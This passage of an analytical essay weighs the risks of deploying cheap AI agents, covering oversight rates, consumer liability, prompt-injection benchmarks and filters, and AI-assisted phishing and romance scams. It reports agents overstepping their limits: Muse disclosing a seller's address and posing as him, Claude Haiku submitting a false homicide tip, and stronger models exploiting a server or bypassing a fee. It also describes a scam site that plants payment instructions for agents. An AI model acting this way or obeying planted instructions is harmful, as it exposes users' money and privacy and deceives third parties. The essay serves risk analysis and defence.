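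The 0.8% is a share of actions, though, and a task takes many. At that rate, about a fifth of 30-action tasks would contain at least one irreversible action, and a 300-step workflow like those in *OSWorld 2.0* would contain two or three on average. The real rate will vary a lot by product. Nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, whereas an email assistant's main job is to send emails, which can't be undone. An irreversible action can also be correct, as most emails to customers presumably are.

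Anthropic treats its figure for human involvement as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw a person in the loop when there was none. At least 27% of calls therefore had no person in the loop. The overlap between these calls and the irreversible ones matters most, because an irreversible action that somebody has checked is much safer than one that nobody saw. The post gives the two shares separately, so the overlap is unknown. People may supervise irreversible actions more closely than others, or these actions may be the routine messages that customers automated first.

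People also supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

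This is a sensible way to supervise programming, where a mistake tends to develop over many steps and the user can test the result before releasing it. It works less well for a bank transfer, which the agent can complete with one click, so the money has gone by the time a user interrupts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges the general problem that less oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users want.

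### What has happened so far

Banks have found AI agents they had not vetted in customers' accounts, according to *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), which cites people familiar with the matter at banks including Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which breaks most banks' rules. In other cases, agents contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

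Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents. A spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." Both can be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution, and an agent that a customer gave access to an account isn't rogue. The article reports bankers' fears about customers' money but no actual losses, which favors the low-stakes view. But many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. If an agent paid the wrong bill, the bank would probably see an ordinary payment, and the customer would be the first person able to notice the mistake.

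In the best-documented case with a consumer agent, Meta's Muse gave out a seller's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). The case involved no payment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account. A buyer asked about a keyboard that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed on Facebook Marketplace. Muse replied at once, agreed on a price and sent the address. Hours later the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The family left after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse, writing as Robb, apologized for having got "tied up".

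Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but said he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that he had left on a setting that let Muse answer messages, and that he expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Buyers eventually need a pickup address, so the disagreement was about when to share it and who decides. Nobody was hurt, but Robb cannot undo the disclosure, and the buyer lost an evening to an agent he had not chosen to use and did not know he was talking to. A much weaker model could have caused the same problems, because all it took was a few text messages.

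Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filed a false tip about a murder with police in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of behavior that the company found in its models. Anthropic had told Haiku to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a police form for tips about an unsolved killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Haiku wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden Haiku to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms.

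The tip did no known damage. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reports that police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic studies its own models closely and still took ten weeks to discover this fault, which suggests that other companies may also be slow to correct theirs.

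The same Anthropic report also covers much stronger models. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there, and Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. So greater ability does create new ways to cause trouble, which is a premise of the early-release argument. But Haiku only had to fill in a form that anyone could use.

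Anthropic judged that all these actions had minimal real-world impact, and the other cases also ended with small losses. The harm stayed small because Lemkin's database had a working restore function, the stranger at Robb's building only wanted a keyboard, and the police website filtered out spam, not because the models were weak. A company that releases an agent to millions of people can't check that each of them will be as lucky.

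### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

US law protects consumers much better from a thief than from their own agent. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, generally limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days of finding out. The limit rises to $500 if they take longer. If a theft appears on their statement and they don't report it within 60 days, no limit applies to later transfers. The rule does not cover business accounts.

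These limits apply only to unauthorized transfers, and a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it. Under the official commentary on the rule, this holds even if that person goes beyond the customer's instructions. If you lend a relative your bank card to withdraw $50 and they take $500, you bear the whole loss unless you had already told the bank that the relative no longer had permission.

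An agent is an awkward fit, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the company operating the agent is the person to whom the customer gave the password, or that the agent is just a tool and the customer made the transfer. Under either argument, the customer bears the loss. The customer could reply that they authorized only a search, not a payment, but the example of the relative counts against them. A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their passwords to anyone, and sharing one could weaken a customer's claim to a refund as well as the account's security.

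Credit cards offer somewhat better protection. Federal law limits the loss from unauthorized use to $50, and cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that they did not accept. But the $50 limit also depends on whether the buyer had authority, including apparent authority, which exists when a seller could reasonably believe the buyer was acting for the cardholder. An agent with a saved card may well have apparent authority. The sale is probably binding too, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

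Better records could settle some disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. A user can sign the exact cart the agent has filled, or sign instructions in advance, such as a description of the goods and a maximum price. These records can show what information each party to the transaction received. If the user signed for $100 and the agent charges $140, the mandate gives the user strong evidence in a dispute.

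If a user signed an authorization to buy running shoes under $100 and the agent bought an ugly pair for $95, the purchase records will show that everything was in order. The records also don't determine whether the user, the shop or the agent's provider bears the loss. Luitel argues that the provider should turn each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and have the user approve them before the agent starts. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking those records to the shop's and the payment service's.

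### Limits that work, and what they miss

Read-only access is the simplest limit. Mills reports that most banks allow it for agents or are moving that way, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent with read-only access can't send money to the wrong place, even if it misreads a page. It can still give bad advice, which the user may follow, or reveal what it has read. Permissions that look safe one at a time may be unsafe together. If an agent has read-only access to a bank account and full access to email, it can email the account details to a stranger, by mistake or because an attacker has hijacked it.

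Separate funds limit how much each user can lose. If a user gives the agent a prepaid card holding $200, with no overdraft or automatic refill, the agent can spend at most $200, whatever it misunderstands and however long the fault lasts. With prepaid cards, each of the 2.5 million daily users in the earlier example could lose the $200 only once, so the maximum loss from a week-long fault would fall from $3.5 billion to $500 million. The total would still be large, but no user would lose more than $200.

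Spending caps work in a similar way if they cover a period of time. With only a $100 cap per purchase, an agent could order the same $90 item every day for a month and spend $2,700. A monthly cap would prevent this. But a cap low enough to make mistakes trivial also blocks useful purchases. The average purchase through Muse was over $200, so a $100 limit would rule out much of what its users want.

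Asking the user for confirmation lowers the failure rate but doesn't cap the loss. How much it lowers the rate depends on whether the agent asks at the right moment and whether the user reads the question. Asking only before irreversible actions seems a good way to use confirmation. Based on Anthropic's 0.8% figure, the agent would then ask about once in every 125 actions, and people are more likely to read a question that comes up so rarely than one that appears at every click.

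The agent or the software around it would have to recognize those actions, and that gets harder as developers move to general-purpose tools. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, as Stein notes, and a developer can require approval for each use. With a general-purpose tool such as a browser, a click might open a photograph or send a month's salary. Stein suggests that permissions could depend on what a general-purpose tool is doing, and that large transfers and legal registrations could require a person to authenticate.

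Spending limits would not have helped Robb or the Philadelphia police, because they don't stop an agent from sharing a home address or submitting a form. Meta could have made Muse ask before sharing the address, and Anthropic could have told Haiku not to submit forms, though that instruction might have failed. The Associated Press also reports a separate case in which one of Anthropic's models submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. A delay on outgoing messages would make some of these actions reversible for a few minutes, but it would have helped Robb only if Muse had also notified him that a message was waiting. He said he never received any notice of the sale.

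## Are weaker models easier for attackers to hijack?

Robb's visitor and the false police tip were accidents. An attacker can also deliberately make an agent misbehave through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or an email. For example, an agent summarizing a user's email might read a message containing an instruction to send the user's private correspondence to a stranger, and follow that instruction as if the user had given it.

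Agents are vulnerable because the software around the model combines the user's request with text from strangers into one long sequence, and the model chooses its next step based on all of it. Developers can label each part and train the model to give the user's words priority, but this only makes confusion less likely. As Syed, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on agents, current models "do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text". Agents can't avoid reading text from strangers, because people use them largely to deal with web pages and emails that somebody else wrote.

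### The attacker supplies the plan

A hijacked agent needs much less skill to do harm than one acting on its own, because the attacker has already decided what to steal and how. The agent only has to carry out the steps, and a model that can't plan a fraud can still forward an email or approve a payment. This weakens the early-release argument that a weak model is safe because it lacks the skill to do great harm.

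How much an attacker can gain therefore depends mostly on the agent's access. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues link the risk to design choices such as whether an agent reads arbitrary outside content, how sensitive its data is, and what it can do besides write text. Anthropic warns in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that prompt injection is especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user. A small model that can read and send someone's email meets both conditions.

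Low ability offers some protection. If an attacker wants a hijacked agent to break into a company's network, the agent's skill matters a lot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that an early version of the small Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 67.6% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. A very weak agent may fail at an attacker's task as it fails at its user's. Anthropic's 2024 agent, which failed 85% of its desktop tests, would have been unreliable at theft too. But most thefts from an inbox or a shopping account take only a few clicks, and an agent that can't manage those won't attract millions of users.

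### Small and large models of the same generation

Researchers use attack success rate to measure how easily attackers can hijack a model. The term can mean the share of attacks that succeed or the chance that at least one of several attempts does, and these can be very different. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases when attackers had ten attempts, and in 63% when they had 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The gap between 63% and 99% suggests that attacks almost always failed in some situations and succeeded easily in others.

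The table below compares stronger and weaker models of the same generation. Anthropic's smallest model is Haiku, followed by Sonnet, Opus and Mythos, the most capable. The 2025 figures are from a November 2025 Anthropic post, the early 2026 figures from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, and the rest from the Opus 5 system card. None of the Claude models had extra safeguards. Where Anthropic tested a model both with and without extended reasoning, the table shows the result with it.

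| Test | What the rate measures | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, November 2025 | Share of attacks that succeed | Opus 4.5: 8.0% | Haiku 4.5: 12.0% |
| Computer use, early 2026 | Success on a single attempt | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Sonnet 4.6: 12.0% |
| Coding, July 2026 | Share of attempts that succeed | Opus 5: 0.56% | Sonnet 5: 0.31% |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Share of attempts that succeed | Opus 5: 0.54% | Sonnet 5: 2.25% |
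| Browser, July 2026 | Share of attempts that succeed | Opus 5: 3.70% | Sonnet 5: 0.93% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | Opus 5: 2.0% | Sonnet 5: 5.9% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 43.9% |

The weaker model was easier to hijack in four of these comparisons and harder in three.

The Gray Swan benchmark gives the best evidence that weaker models are more vulnerable. Gray Swan built it with AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Contestants looked for ways to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Each is designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. Among the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, attackers succeeded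 within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

Anthropic published these results and its own models did best, so readers may reasonably be wary of the comparison between companies. If anything, the method favored its rivals, because Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards and tested the other models through public services that may have had some. This difference doesn't affect the ranking among OpenAI's own models, unless OpenAI protected its cheaper ones less.

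In the July browser test, by contrast, the stronger model was easier to hijack than the weaker one. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 simulated environments and had ten attempts in each. Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, followed the attacker's instructions in 29.7% of attempts, about 32 times as often as Sonnet 5.

Results for small models are also mixed. Pogorelec reports that in coding and computer-use tests, Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's strongest models at resisting attackers who adapted to its responses. On the Gray Swan benchmark it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly in tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 differed about twentyfold in hacking skill, so if resistance to hijacking followed general ability, Haiku should have done much worse in all these tests.

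### Later models and better filters

A model's generation seems to matter more than its size. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. The smaller Sonnet 5 was also much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, although the two were about equal on the Gray Swan benchmark.

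Anthropic attributes some of its progress to training in which it shows its models simulated web pages containing hostile instructions and rewards them for refusing to comply. A company can train small models this way as well as large ones, which may explain why a model's ability is such a poor guide to how easily it can be hijacked. Such training could also explain why Sonnet 5 did better on the Gray Swan benchmark than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

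One problem for the early-release argument is that companies that release agents early do so before they have learned to defend them. Syed and colleagues describe an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attackers succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. A supporter of early release can reply that companies learned what to train against partly because people were using and attacking these products. That may also be true, but users of the first versions bore more of the risk.

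Progress has also been less steady than it appears from the latest figures. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that testers then hijacked the next model, Mythos Preview, in only one of 148 browser environments. A few months later, other testers hijacked Mythos 5 in 71 of 129. The two tests used different environments, so Mythos 5 may not be worse than Mythos Preview, but a nearly perfect score on one set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a model will resist the next set.

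Some tests may also overstate how well new models resist hijacking. In the July coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker practiced on older models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5, but real attackers would eventually practice on Opus 5 too. The latest evidence is still encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but it also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

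Developers can protect weak and strong models alike by adding filters around them. Some filters check what an agent reads for hostile instructions, while others check what it is about to do. These are Anthropic's browser results from November 2025, when an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, beside those from July 2026:

| Model | Without safeguards | With Anthropic's best safeguards at the time |
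|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 (2026) | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 (2026) | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5 (2026) | 3.70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | 29.7% | 0% |

The tests used different attacks, so the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that it was four times as easy to hijack as Opus 4.5. But the effect of the filters within each test is clear, and by 2026 it was much larger than any difference between models. With filters, Mythos 5 went from the second-worst result of that year to no successful attacks. Other companies' filters also help. VentureBeat reports that two Meta tools together cut the attack success rate on a public set of 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

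This is the most encouraging evidence for people who want to release cheap agents, because a company can put a good filter around a small model. But the company has to choose to add one, and anyone can download an open model and connect it to a bank account without a filter. Even a filtered agent still carries some risk. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.23% by the rule of three, or 2.3% if one cautiously counts only the 129 separate environments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

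### Four models that paid a scammer

In mid-2026, the security company Zscaler found a website, disguised as software documentation, that told AI agents to buy a fake $3 license. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes how Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, then tested it on the site with 26 language models. Four made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

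Meta released the two Llama models as open models in 2024. Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's faster, cheaper models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was its flagship for much of 2025. All four were behind the strongest models by the time Zscaler published, which fits the idea that weaker models are easier to hijack. But four failures are too few to separate the effects of a model's size, its age and the company that trained it.

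Zscaler also tested the models on a second fraudulent site, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted the fake site when it could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 judged the fake legitimate after reading it alongside other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake. Neither model had paid for the fake license. The same model could be safe or unsafe depending on what else the agent's developer gave it to read.

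The payment test was realistic in some ways. Zscaler used a site that a criminal had put online, and its agent could find and pay for things without help, as many products can. But Zscaler wrote the agent itself, told it to operate independently, and set no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible exposure. The agent ran in a closed environment with no real money. Four of the 26 models failed in this one unguarded setup, which does not mean that a commercial shopping agent has a 15% chance of paying a scammer.

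A spending cap would probably have changed little. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, said in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the scammer may have kept the sums small to stay under agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. He recommends that a person approve every payment. That would have given the user a chance to ask why the agent was buying a license.

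### From a rate to a number of victims

One hostile page can hijack any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a victim. If 100,000 agents read such a page and the attack works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks 1,000 of them. This is why Anthropic described a 1% success rate as "meaningful risk" when it published its 2025 results. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean 200 and 3,100 hijacked agents of the 100,000. The real number would probably be much lower or much higher than these averages, because a page that hijacks one copy of a model tends to hijack other copies too.

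The harm from 1,000 hijacked agents depends on the attacker's aim, even when the model and the attack's success rate are the same. If each agent pays $3 for a fake license, the total loss is $3,000, which is trivial across 100,000 users. If each instead sends the attacker a tax return from its user's inbox, 1,000 people face a risk of identity theft that a refund won't remove.

The number of hijackings in normal use should be far lower, because few pages are hostile. If the imaginary agent that handles 30 million tasks a day read ten pages per task, and one page in a million contained an attack, it would read 300 hostile pages a day. At a 1% success rate, three of them would hijack it. If users caught two thirds of these hijackings at a confirmation step, one a day would get through. The share of hostile pages matters as much as the success rate in this calculation, but it is harder to estimate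 because attackers can add more pages whenever attacks are profitable.

Filters also lower the total, unless the 1% already accounts for them, as Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 did. Confirmation helps most with payments. An agent that asks before buying may still reveal private information without asking, as Muse did when it sent out Robb's address.

Testers also have advantages that most criminals lack. Anthropic points out that its adaptive attackers could practice on the test scenarios and make many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with each try. But a criminal can subscribe to a popular consumer agent and practice on it privately, so the testers' advantage is probably smallest for the products with the most users.

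### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals are already trying to hijack AI agents. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) described both of the campaigns Zscaler reported as active in July. Zscaler traced the fake license to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account had ten projects that linked to similar websites. According to SC Media, some of these sites asked agents to pay for market analyses or to settle copyright disputes.

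Zscaler found no confirmed victims. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent made it.

More worryingly, Kim and colleagues write that attackers have used prompt injection to reach private code on GitHub and are exploiting web agents to get into people's bank accounts. But they don't separate thefts by criminals from demonstrations by security researchers, who often attack their own accounts to prove that a method works. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible on a particular product, but not how many people have lost money.

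Defenders of early release can fairly cite the small number of known victims as some evidence that hijacking has not yet caused large losses, but this evidence is weaker because victims are hard to find. A $3 charge for a software license looks like many other charges on a programmer's card statement, and a bank that can't tell whether its customer directed an agent is even less likely to notice that a stranger did. Someone whose agent forwarded a private email may never find out.

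## How much do cheap, weak models help fraud and spam?

A criminal who wants money can use their own model to write to people directly instead of hijacking somebody else's agent. The model only has to write believable messages, without access to anyone's account or any skill at breaking into computers. Models had that ability well before they could reliably use a web browser.

### When an attempt pays

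On average, a fraudster profits from an attempt if

chance of success × takings per success > cost of the attempt

Suppose one scam message in 10,000 brings in $500, so that each message earns 5 cents on average. A worker who is paid $2 an hour and writes 20 personalized messages an hour costs a fraud gang 10 cents per message, so the gang would lose money by hiring one. If a model writes equally convincing messages for 1 cent each, the gang makes 4 cents per message. A million messages would then cost $10,000 and take $50,000 from 100 victims. Even if the model were half as convincing as the worker, each message would earn 2.5 cents and the gang would still profit.

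Cheap, weak models can save criminals much money only on messages that used to take a person's time, either because each one is written for its recipient or because someone has to keep a conversation going. Sending a million copies of the same email already costs almost nothing, so a model can't make it much cheaper.

### Phishing emails

Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information, often by getting them to click a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how well AI could do this on 101 people from university communities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

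| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down to get past email filters | 12% |
| An email by human experts | 54% |
| A personal email by AI, with no human help | 54% |
| A personal email by AI, which a person could correct | 56% |

For the AI emails, OpenAI's GPT-4o researched each person online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. Both were among the strongest models of 2024, but they were weak by the safety frameworks' standards. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered Anthropic's 2024 agent.

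The researchers assigned people at random, so the trial is good evidence that the AI emails caused more clicks than ordinary spam. It doesn't show that AI writes better phishing emails than experts do. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails could be between about 35% and 70%.

The researchers then estimated what such emails would earn. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, that each payment is $136, and that the criminal's time is worth $5.47 an hour, an average Russian wage. The figures per email follow from their assumptions:

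| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Expected takings | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Profit | –$1.01 | $1.58 |
| Profit per hour of human time | –$2.00 | $94.80 |

Expected takings are almost identical for the human expert and the AI, so nearly all the difference in profit comes from cost. On these figures, a human expert would break even only if 86% of recipients clicked, while the AI would need 4.4%. A model that got one-twelfth as many recipients to click as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did would still cover its costs.

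However, the comparison overstates AI's advantage. It counts half an hour of labor for every human-written email, but the experts in the trial wrote one email, about a research project open to all disciplines, and sent it to their whole group. That half hour costs 11 cents per person when spread over 25 people, which makes the human email slightly more profitable than the AI one. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that a general email worked well for a small group of academics and probably wouldn't for a larger, more varied group. AI therefore has a cost advantage when no single email suits everyone.

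The 2.35% is also a guess, since it comes from marketing data on legitimate businesses. At the lowest rate the researchers considered, 0.6%, the AI's profit falls to $17.90 an hour. They estimate that building the tool would take about $16,120 of an engineer's time, which a criminal would recover after emailing roughly 10,000 people at the middle rate or 54,000 at the lowest.

A model's ability matters up to a point. In a 2023 study that the researchers use for comparison, 25% of AI-written phishing emails needed no changes. In 2024, the share was 71%. A criminal with a 2023 model would have had to pay somebody to fix most of the emails or accept fewer clicks.

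Reuters tested simpler emails on older people in 2025. Its reporters got chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people (Reuters, republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Heiding and Lermen (2025) describe the trial in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

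Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their employees with 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. But the 11% is a share of people, and only 4.5% of the chatbots' emails succeeded, slightly below Proofpoint's figure.

This trial had no group that received human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. A criminal would have saved little time by using a chatbot, because the emails were templates with a space for the recipient's name, and a person could have written all nine in an afternoon. Heiding and Lermen suggest, but did not test, that a model could help scammers evade filters by writing thousands of versions of the same email, since many filters look for text that has appeared in earlier scams.

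All five chatbots were mainstream products at the time. Emails written by Meta AI drew eight of the 12 clicks, and those written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none, but the trial was too small to rank the chatbots.

### Scams that take weeks

Some scams take far more labor than sending an email. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts somebody by text for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run these scams. Most were trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did nothing but find victims and win their trust, mostly by following scripts.

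All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward said workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, had it translate their own replies into languages such as Portuguese and Arabic, or asked it for a more upper-class tone. Three former forced laborers gave Reuters similar accounts.

None of the insiders knew of a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access to a model. So the example above, in which the model costs a tenth as much as the worker, did not yet apply to the longest conversations. That may change as models get cheaper, and a syndicate that no longer needs a building full of captives would also be harder for police to find.

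Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win people's trust as well as a person can. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), while the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human partners.

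Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, wrote the AI's messages. It was still weak in the same sense, since Anthropic released it with only Level 2 safeguards. Much of the disguise came from ordinary software around the model, which added typing errors, split long messages and delayed replies. A single instruction not to reveal that it was an AI was enough to make the model pose as a person.

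The trial is better evidence that people trusted the AI than that it would outperform a real scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas scammers have months of practice and face the threat of violence if they miss a quota. The staff also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, so some of the gap may come from which app people wanted. Agreeing to install a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

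### AI in the crime figures

Crime figures can show that criminals use AI, but not how much crime would have happened without it.

The FBI's annual report on internet crime counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. Total reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports that 22,364 complaints were AI-related and involved losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

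Qasim thinks the AI figure is probably too low, because it includes only victims who noticed the AI and reported it. That seems right for text, since people can rarely tell whether a model wrote an email. The figure may also include some people who mentioned AI because a scammer had sold them a fake AI investment, which would inflate it.

Even if all of the $893 million were new losses, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase in losses between 2024 and 2025. Victims in the AI cases lost an average of about $40,000 each, close to the average of about $39,000 for the roughly 453,000 online fraud complaints in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

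Fraud was growing before criminals had chatbots. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing complaints rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. By 2025, complaints had fallen to 191,561, although models had become much better at writing phishing emails. Complaints are a poor measure of attempts, because most people delete a phishing email without telling the FBI. But the fall still needs explaining before the rise in total losses can count as proof that AI is driving fraud, because phishing is the crime that AI most obviously makes cheaper.

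AI companies' own reports of misuse describe what criminals asked a model to do, but rarely what came of it. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware, while the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. Criminals may have been losing interest in AI-written phishing, but we can't tell from this sample, because Anthropic chose accounts whose techniques it could describe in detail and sees only people who use Claude. OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models, but that count doesn't measure victims or losses.

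The best recent evidence that cheap models help criminals comes from computer intrusions, not fraud. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks.

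This fits the formula well, because a forgotten password on an obscure server is worth a few cents of computing even if it may not be worth a skilled person's afternoon. However, the NCSC called the open models "capable", so its finding is about cheap models and not necessarily weak ones. The finding is also only weeks old. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* reports that, at the start of November, officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of weaknesses AI was uncovering.

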